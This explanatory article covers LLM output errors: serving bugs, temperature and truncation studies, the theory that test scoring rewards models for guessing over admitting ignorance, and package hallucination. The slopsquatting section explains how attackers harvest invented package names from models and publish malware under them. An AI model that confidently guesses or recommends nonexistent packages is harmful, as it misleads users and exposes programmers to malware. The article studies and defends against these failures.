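Their tool runs the same input through the suspect software and a trusted implementation, then compares the results of each component. Since rounding makes even correct results differ, the tool calculates a ratio:

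R = ‖X_T − Y‖ / ‖X_R − Y‖

X_T is the suspect software's result, and X_R is the trusted implementation's result at the same low precision. Y is the trusted result at full precision, and the bars measure the overall size of a difference. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. A ratio near 1 means rounding could explain the difference. The tool looks for the first component at which the ratio rises and stays high. On a set of real bugs, it found the cause at the first attempt in 80% of cases, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

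### Similar incidents in 2026

In August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok received strings of unrelated words. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* quotes one reply, to a request for a PDF, that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". The failure looked like ChatGPT's in 2024 but may have had a different cause. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it seemed to affect only direct requests on Grok's website, while Grok's account on X still worked. This makes a fault in the serving software plausible. xAI did not reply to a request for comment. The Grok account described a "rare temporary generation glitch", but that description is a chatbot's output and so is poor evidence of the cause.

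Claude users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and told the model to write shorter answers. A bug also deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. The software that generates the tokens was working properly, but at first the complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and Anthropic's tests failed to reproduce the problems.

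ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from training. Mentions rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and two-thirds of them came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, according to Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses?*. OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures while training that personality. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* explains that the habit then spread because the company used the model's answers to train later versions. Unlike the token-selection bugs, this habit was learned, so OpenAI retired the personality and removed the creature words from its training data.

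## Question answering at different temperatures

When the serving software works properly, moving the temperature between 0 and 1 usually changes a model's accuracy on factual questions by only a few percentage points. Some models break down above 1, and some get stuck in loops at 0. Most wrong answers at everyday settings come from what the model has learned, and changing the temperature does little to prevent them.

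### Thirteen models between 0.7 and 1.3

La Rosa gave his thirteen open models 50 questions from each of two standard tests, three times at each temperature. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions with ten options, which need longer working. The table shows percentage accuracy with no truncation.

| Model | MMLU-Pro at 0.7 | at 1.0 | at 1.3 | Points lost, 0.7 to 1.3 | Points lost on GSM8K |
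|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 | 28.7 | 9.3 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 27.3 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 9.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
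| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 2.7 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | −0.7 | 2.7 |

The top six models account for the large losses mentioned earlier, which came from answers that ran to the length limit or never stated a choice. The other seven lost less than 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B hit the limit on 11% of the MMLU-Pro questions at temperature 0.7 and on 86% at 1.3. One of its answers began with a sensible plan for an accounting problem and ended in strings such as "sediment conduit France called coaching".

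An answer can also hit the limit because it is long. La Rosa therefore had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, label 152 answers without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. It judged all eight of the Llama-3.1 answers that hit the limit at 1.3 to be gibberish, and all eight at 0.7 to be coherent working cut off by the limit.

Some models also reasoned worse at a temperature of 1.3 even when they finished their answers. Hermes-3 got 48% of its completed MMLU-Pro answers right, compared with 64% under greedy decoding on the same questions. Llama-3.1 matched its greedy score of 79%, but the comparison covers only the 19 of 150 answers it completed.

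Small differences in the table mean little, because 50 questions give a noisy estimate. Hermes-3 seems to lose 11 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, but it scored 42.7% at both in a second run. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business, because the test groups its questions by subject and La Rosa took the first 50. He repeated the test on three models with questions from all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B lost 6 and 7, so the large gap between models does not depend on the subject.

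### When truncation helps

Truncation sampling should help most where gibberish is the problem, and La Rosa's results are consistent with this. He compared four truncation rules with plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 on six of the models that held their accuracy. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. His statistical upper limit on the largest true gain was 9 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

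Llama-3.1-8B gained much more. The next table shows its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four versions of the model that store its weights at different precisions. Top-nσ, the rule in the last row, keeps every token whose raw score lies within n standard deviations of the highest score.

| Rule | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 |
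| Top-k, 40 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |

Top-p recovered the least at 1.3, probably because it must keep 95% of the probability, which at a high temperature includes many bad tokens. Top-nσ avoids this problem because temperature divides every raw score by the same number, which leaves the same tokens within the limit. Top-p works much better at 1.3 if the software truncates before it applies the temperature, though the order hardly matters at everyday settings. Truncating first raised Llama-3.1-8B's score at 1.3 from 16.0% to 37.5%.

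These results help explain why earlier research reported larger benefits. The papers that introduced min-p and top-nσ tested them at temperatures from 1.5 to 3, where even the more robust models fail. Gemma-3-12B lost only 3 points on MMLU-Pro at 1.3, but 39 at 1.5. La Rosa tested three models at 2.0, and top-nσ was the only rule that let all three keep at least half of their accuracy at 0.7.

For questions with one right answer, lowering the temperature works just as well as truncation. Greedy decoding scored 54.0% on the same Llama-3.1-8B test, higher than any rule in the table. Truncation is more useful to someone who wants a high temperature for another reason, such as variety.

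### Small effects between 0 and 1

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), the largest study of temperature and factual accuracy, tested models on questions about documents in the prompt. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate the documents from it, so every question had a known answer that no model could have seen in training. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, and any specific answer to these was a fabrication.

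Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times each. The prompts were about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, although only 11 models took the 200,000-token prompts. The study processed 172 billion tokens, more than 99% of them input.

Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, or 60%. This is fairly good evidence in its favour, because four settings were tested and zero would have been best about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference. Roig presents the result as a challenge to the habit of always choosing zero, since another setting was best in the remaining 40%.

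The same point weakens his claim that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. Temperature zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 42 combinations, while the three higher settings together had the lowest in 48, an average of 16 each. The 90 combinations are also not independent, because many are the same model on different hardware.

Changing the temperature usually made little difference to scores. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, and the gap rarely exceeded 3. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.1 405B, with a gap of nearly 8 points. By comparison, the best model at that length, GLM 4.5, scored 97.4%, and the worst, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 24.8%. Longer prompts could also lower scores far more than a poor choice of temperature. GLM 4.6 fell from 93.3% at 32,000 tokens to 37.7% at 200,000.

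Temperature mattered even less when models had to answer from memory. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, sources give both August 26 and August 27, 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth. They prompted each model to state every value it recalled, and counted an answer as complete if it gave all the documented ones. Four open models answered all the questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model, and no change was statistically significant. By contrast, turning on reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's share by 13 points.

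Findings vary more for tasks in which one mistake ruins the result. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code that simulates mechanical systems such as pendulums and vehicles. A program compared each simulation with an expert's, and a single wrong mass or joint position could make it fail the comparison. Six open models did 1,000 of these tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1.

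Two Gemma 4 models did about equally well at every temperature. Ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1, and the other models also declined when they answered without extended reasoning. Chance errors would produce a steady decline like this, since a wrong number in a simulation stays wrong.

### Loops at temperature zero

One of the models in the mechanics study, gpt-oss:20b, did worse as temperature rose at its lowest reasoning effort but better at a higher one. Gerstmayr and colleagues treat this as normal for reasoning models and ran most of theirs at the default temperature, but they do not explain it. Loops are a plausible cause, since the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested all looped at low temperature.

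Long prompts can have a similar effect on models that don't write out long chains of working. Roig counted how often an answer reached the maximum length without finishing:

| Model and prompt length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
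| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |

At 32,000 tokens, most models almost never failed in this way at any temperature. Roig suggests that long prompts give repetitive patterns more chance to form.

He treats every unfinished answer as an endless loop, which his evidence does not fully support. La Rosa's check found some answers that hit the limit only because they were long. But such answers would not become so much rarer as the temperature rises, so loops probably account for most of the difference.

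Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. This makes sense for long prompts, where accuracy hardly depends on temperature but a loop leaves the user with no answer. For short prompts, there is less reason to raise the temperature above zero, except with a reasoning model. Loops tend to occur at low temperatures and gibberish at high ones, so a temperature that prevents loops in one model can cause gibberish in another.

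### Why errors remain at temperature zero

Greedy decoding repeats whatever the model has learned, including wrong or incomplete answers. Pan and colleagues found that even the strongest models gave every documented answer to only about half the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave complete answers to 50% of the questions and partial answers to 47%, and failed completely on 2%. They report using temperature zero for the models accessed through vendors' interfaces, although some recent commercial models ignore or reject that setting.

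The missing answers were usually the less common ones. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a large collection of web text supported each answer. Models were more likely to give both answers when the rarer one appeared in more documents, and more likely to give only the more common one when that answer alone appeared more often. The collection only stands in for the training data, which most vendors keep secret, but the pattern fits how models learn. If most of the training text repeats a mistake, the mistake becomes the most probable answer.

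Models also invent answers when they have learned nothing relevant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this partly with statistics and partly with how developers score models.

The statistical part begins with an easier task. Suppose a model sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and has to sort them. A model that generated only valid statements could do this by accepting any statement to which it gave a high enough probability. If a model can't sort the statements reliably, it must therefore also make mistakes when it generates them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often:

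generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. For someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and very few valid answers, so |V| / |E| is below 0.01. If the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly and δ is zero, it will generate errors at least 19% of the time.

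A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share that doesn't appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% wrong.

This limit applies to a model that samples from well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, tends to produce such probabilities. Lowering the temperature distorts them, and later training can too. A low temperature can reduce errors when the right date is already the most probable. If the model has learned nothing about a birthday and all the dates are about equally likely, greedy decoding picks one date, which is almost certainly wrong, and repeats it every time.

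Under the theory, a model can still avoid false answers by responding "I don't know". The second part of the argument is that models rarely do this because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests end up rewarding guesses. MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests that La Rosa used, scores answers this way.

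Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with an even chance of being right loses 1 point on average, so the model scores higher by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, and that estimating uncertainty properly would make each answer more expensive. His objection is about whether vendors would adopt the remedy and does not affect the explanation of why models guess. More seriously, Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two scoring schemes and compare them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

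The results on documents give the second part some indirect support. Two of Roig's models were about equally good at finding facts in the documents, with Llama 3.1 70B answering 90% of these questions correctly and GLM 4.5 Air 91%. On questions about things that did not exist, Llama fabricated an answer 49.5% of the time even at its best temperature, while GLM did so only 3.4% of the time. Rare facts can't explain this gap, because the right response was that the documents did not contain the answer. Roig suspects that some developers train their models specifically to resist fabrication, though he had no access to the training methods.

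### What predicts sensitivity to temperature

Neither size nor age predicts how temperature will affect a model's score. In La Rosa's test, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost less than a point on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3.5-9B lost 29. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B both came out in 2026, but Gemma lost only 5. Storing the weights at lower precision did not change which models failed.

The later stages of training seem to matter. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Hermes lost half as many points as Llama. La Rosa also cites Grover (2026), who concluded that training a model to follow instructions is the main source of robustness to temperature. Neither study identifies which part of that training is responsible.

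The temperature at which a model fails also depends on the task. All three models that La Rosa tested up to 2.0 failed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, probably because longer answers give errors more time to build up. Reasoning makes answers longer still, but its effect varies. It made gpt-oss:20b do better at higher temperatures between 0 and 1. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3, compared with 3 points with reasoning off, although the reasoning test had only 25 questions.

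An operator can check whether a model breaks down at a higher temperature without knowing the right answers. La Rosa compared outputs at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 and counted how many hit the length limit or lacked the final sentence that the prompt had asked for. At least one count rose by 20 points or more in all six models that broke down and in none of the others. The check detects gibberish, but the operator still needs an answer key to detect fluent wrong answers.

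Much less is known about the most capable commercial models. La Rosa's models had at most 12 billion parameters, and Roig tested only open models. Gerstmayr and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 only at their default settings, and Pan and colleagues compared temperatures only on open models. The robustness of the Gemma 4 models suggests that newer commercial models might also be stable, but the results for Qwen3.5-9B are a reason not to assume so. Where a vendor no longer accepts a temperature setting, only the vendor can test how temperature affects the model's answers.

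## Software packages that do not exist

Programmers usually add packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, to the code they write themselves. Python programmers download most of theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. When a language model writes code, it names the packages the code needs, and some of them don't exist. These package hallucinations help researchers separate chance errors from learned ones, because a program can check whether each name is in the registry. Unlike a wrong birthday, they also create a security risk.

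### How an invented name becomes an attack

If nobody has registered the name, the install command fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can publish a package under that name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a popular model thousands of ordinary coding questions, note which suggested packages don't exist, and publish malware under those names. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion installs the malware, which can start running during the installation. Registering the names is free, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting them from five models costs about $1,160.

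Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names to exploit typing errors. Slopsquatting can affect even users who copy the model's command exactly.

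An experiment showed that people install such packages. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* describes how security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept giving instead of the correct one. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some were probably automated, but Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the documentation of one of its projects.

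Invented names can also spread without a model generating them again. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that a researcher at Aikido Security found the name react-codeshift in AI-written instructions for coding agents. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People had copied the instructions into 237 projects on GitHub. The researcher registered the name to keep it from attackers, and the package then started getting downloads.

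Deliberate attacks are harder to attribute to names that models invent. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links almost 800 malicious npm packages, all published within 48 hours, to such names. But attackers can make up plausible names too, so the names alone don't prove the link. The evidence is better for web addresses, which models also invent. *What is AI squatting?* (Kumari) describes a case in which researchers saw several models give the same unregistered address for a postal operator's marketplace. Attackers registered it 23 days later and used it to collect card details.

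### How often models invented packages in 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*. They tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 on two sets of prompts. One set contained popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The other contained coding tasks that a model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

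Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, since a package's name in the code can differ from its name in the registry. The researchers collected names in three ways. They took names from any install commands in the output, asked the model which packages its code required, and then gave it only the original task and asked which packages that required. They looked up each name in a list of registered packages from January 10, 2024.

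Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) weren't on the list, and these included 205,474 distinct names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named on average, while the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model, a small version of DeepSeek Coder, had a rate of 13.63%. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so most of the names came from asking the model which packages to install. The rates may therefore not apply to install commands that a model includes without being asked.

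Few of the invented names were slight misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each invented Python name into the closest real one. Only 13.4% needed one or two changes, and 48.6% needed six or more. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were packages that had once been on PyPI and then disappeared, so outdated training data explains very few of them.

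Root.cz repeats a claim by Aikido Security that 38% of the names were blends of two real packages. The figure seems instead to be the share of names three to five character changes away from a real one. That group would include blends such as react-codeshift, which is five changes from react-codemod, but also many names that aren't blends.

### Temperature, truncation and repeated runs

Spracklen and colleagues then varied the settings on two OpenAI models and two open ones, using Python only. For the OpenAI models, the rate of invented packages rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, then sharply above 1. At 2, the highest value OpenAI allowed, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages and GPT-4 invented 8.9%. The open models accepted temperatures up to 5, and at 5 they invented more packages than they got right. This matches the results on factual questions, where temperature mattered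 most above 1. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses invented packages as its example of what a badly chosen temperature can cause.

The researchers tried truncation with top-p values from 0.4 to 0.8 and, on the open models, top-k from 5 to 15 and min-p from 0.1 to 0.3. These strict settings remove far more than the tail of the distribution, yet the rate of invented names rose by 1.16% on average. In a name like react-codeshift, each part is a likely continuation of the one before, so truncation may not remove any of them.

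Spracklen and colleagues randomly chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times. It came back only once in 3% of cases and never in 39%.

This pattern means that the model produced most of the names either in nearly every run or rarely. A name with a 95% chance of appearing in any given run has a 60% chance of appearing in all ten, while a name with a 50% chance per run has a 0.1% chance of doing so. A name with a 5% chance per run has a 60% chance of never returning. The model seems to have learned the names that always returned, while those that never returned look like chance errors.

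The sample over-represents persistent names, because it included only prompts that had already produced an invented package, and a name that appears in most runs is more likely to appear in the first one. The 43% therefore applies to the invented names that users see. One-off names must make up a larger share of all the names a model could invent than they do of this sample.

A nonexistent package name is most dangerous when the model produces it in every run, because an attacker can find it by asking the same kinds of questions as programmers do and can expect the model to keep recommending it. An attacker who registers a one-off name will probably never get a victim, because the model may never produce that name again.

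Lowering the temperature makes these names more predictable. Suppose a model chooses between two single-token names, an invented one with probability 0.8 and a real one with probability 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance that ten runs all give the invented name is 11%. At 0.5 it is 55%, and greedy decoding gives the invented name every time. Greedy decoding would also remove an invented name that had a probability of 0.2, but that name was already of little use to an attacker.

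In 2024, 81% of the nonexistent package names were each unique to one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. An attacker therefore usually had to choose which model's users to target.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The fourth version of his paper, dated November 2026, replaces all his earlier figures because he had used old lists of packages and counted some correct code as wrong. For example, Python programs import the package opencv-python under the name cv2, so code that imports cv2 is correct even if no package has that name. Correcting such mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

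The new version checks each name against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counts as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it, even if somebody registered it later. Invented names ranged from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of all answers contained at least one invented package. Tasks based on package descriptions had about twice the rate of Stack Overflow questions.

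These rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, so the best models seem to have improved little in two years. The main change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now invents packages about as often as the commercial ones, at 4.80%. The comparison over time is rough, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model. The prompts have also been public since January 2025. If the newer models were trained on them, the true rates could be higher.

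All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of every model, although four of the names are in a part of npm that outsiders can't use. More than half of the 104 differ from the name of a real package by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name. No vendor can fix this by retraining only its own model.

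Churilov also measured how often somebody registers an invented name. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 names (1.1%) had become real packages, and at least one contained malware. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers sometimes register names to protect them, so the number of attacks is unknown. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

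Publishing the names did not visibly attract attackers. Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names online for six months, so he compared those names with the rest. One of the 104 published names became a package, as did 24 of the 2,178 others. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the main test could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to at least about 10.5%.

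The replication doesn't test temperature or repetition, because Churilov used default settings and ran each prompt once per model. The shared names still suggest that learned errors persist in newer models, because five models drawing tokens independently would be unlikely to invent the same 104 names.

### A Rust study that found no effect of temperature

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested the effect of temperature on code written in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Six models produced 16,764 pieces of code containing 48,494 references to crates, and 22.23% of the references matched no known crate. When four of the models repeated the tasks at different temperatures, the rates hardly changed. One Qwen model's rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% at temperatures from 0 to 5.

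The statistical test covered the five temperatures, from 0 to 2, that all four models accepted. It compared the variation between temperatures with the variation left after removing differences between models. A ratio near 1 means that temperature explains no more than noise would. The result was F(4,12) = 0.92 (p = 0.49), so differences at least this large would appear about half the time even if temperature had no effect.

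The test used only 20 numbers, one rate for each model at each temperature, and it treated the temperatures as five unordered categories, which made a slow, steady rise harder to detect. It therefore can't rule out a modest effect of temperature. The choice of model did have a significant effect in the same test (p = 0.02).

The errors the study counts are also less sensitive to randomness than invented packages would be. In about 45% of them, the model referred incorrectly to a real part of Rust's standard library, such as "thread" or "duration". These are grammar mistakes, and a model that has learned the wrong grammar will repeat them at any temperature. Five of the ten most common "invented" names were trefcell, tu32, ttcplistener, thashset and tpoll. Each is a real Rust term with a "t" in front, probably because the software that extracted the names misread the code for a tab character,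 which temperature would also have little influence on.

The flat result at temperature 5 is suspicious, because the open models in the Python tests broke down at such values. The software may have truncated before it applied the temperature. The study provides little evidence about slopsquatting, because Rust downloads a crate only if the programmer lists it in a separate file.

A larger comparison did find that removing the random draw had a limited effect. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They counted standard-library names as correct. On average, the models invented 29.7% of their packages at temperature 1 and 25.6% under greedy decoding, a reduction of about a seventh.

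The average combines opposite effects. Greedy decoding halved the rate of the smallest Qwen model, from 46.9% to 23.3%, but raised that of the smallest DeepSeek model from 38.9% to 51.7%. For two other models, the published greedy rates are identical to the ordinary ones in all four languages. This is very unlikely if one set of answers involved random draws and the other didn't, so the data may contain a mistake, and the true average effect could be somewhat different.

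### Retrieval, self-checking and further training

Most invented names still appear under greedy decoding, so other remedies are needed. Spracklen and colleagues tried three on two open models. For retrieval, they built a database of statements about what 20,000 popular Python packages can do, and added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. For self-checking, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, and had it try again up to five times if the answer was no. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on its earlier answers after removing the invented packages. The table shows the share of packages that each model invented.

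| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at writing code. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few users would accept a coding assistant that solves half as many problems, and customers of commercial models usually can't retrain them.

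Self-checking depends on whether a model can recognise package names it has invented. DeepSeek, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo classified more than 75% of their own package names correctly. CodeLlama classified almost every name as valid, so checking hardly helped it. If these errors are learned, it is surprising that so many models could detect them. Judging a name may be easier for a model than producing the right one, much as Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination treats classifying statements as easier than generating them.

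The gains were smaller in Rust. Self-checking lowered three models' rates by 2 to 3 percentage points, from about 20%. Retrieval lowered two of those rates by 1 to 2 points and slightly raised the third.

Retrieval did better in the four-language comparison, where it reduced the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. But it raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models, and the average for that language rose from 23.4% to 36.1%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm database or how they searched it. An operator should therefore test retrieval separately for each language before relying on it.

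### Changing how the model picks tokens

Some researchers have tried to make a model's choice of tokens more factual. A method called DoLa compares the scores that a model computes in its early layers with those from its final layers, and favours tokens whose scores rise along the way, on the theory that later layers contain more factual knowledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, trained a small additional program to decide when to make this comparison. They reported up to 9.23% fewer invented packages than with greedy decoding, depending on the model.

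Djire and colleagues did not reproduce this success. They tested both methods and two others that use a second model. Contrastive decoding is meant to favour tokens to which a larger model gives a higher probability than a smaller one does, and nudging takes the next token from another model when the main one has low confidence. The last column averages the rates they published, excluding those for the two DeepSeek models, on which several methods failed badly.

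| Method | All eight models | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Self-checking | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 17.3% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |

Without the DeepSeek models, every method beats ordinary sampling, but only retrieval and nudging beat greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation. Djire and colleagues used one configuration per method for all models. Tuning each method for each model might improve the results, but a method that needs this is a poor general defence. Nudging also introduced syntax errors when the models wrote complete programs, including in 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs.

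All these rates apply to honest requests. When Djire and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for a package that didn't exist, the models usually accepted the false name. Mistral 7B's rate of invented Python packages under ordinary sampling rose from 12.4% to 65.6%. Greedy decoding gave almost the same rate, 66.3%, because the false name in the prompt had become a likely continuation. Retrieval lowered the rate to 41.5% and self-checking to 48.7%. A programmer could accidentally cause the same problem by pasting in a wrong name from a tutorial.

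### Checking names before installing them

Looking up each package in the registry adds little security. The install command already fails if the name doesn't exist, and a lookup can't catch a package that an attacker has already registered. A lookup does catch most invented names, since only about 1% became real packages in the six months Churilov studied. This saves the programmer a failed installation, or lets the software request another name from the model.

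A model can also recommend a real, harmless package that is wrong for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, and the right one for PDF files is tabula-py.

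Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, add a second check for names that exist. A classifier uses ten features of the name and its PyPI record to judge whether the package looks suspicious. They tested the system with coding models that run on a user's own machine, and 76% of runs produced code with no invented packages. The rate of invented names was at most 10% on routine prompts, but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke them.

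An organisation can go further and allow only packages from an approved list. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective than a simple lookup, but call it blunt because someone has to keep the list current. If a retrieval database copies the registry automatically, an attacker's package would enter the database too. Limiting the database to popular packages makes this harder for the attacker.

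Mynavi News recommends that individual programmers check a package's publisher, release history and dependencies. A new package from an unknown publisher deserves suspicion. But tabula would pass a test based on age alone, so the programmer also has to read what the package does.

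## Stories, ideas and code: whether more randomness brings more novelty

Researchers who study creativity usually require an output to be both novel and useful. An output is novel if it differs from existing examples of its kind. Usefulness depends on the task, since code has to work and a story has to make sense to its readers. An invented package name, for example, is novel but no use to a programmer. Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another.

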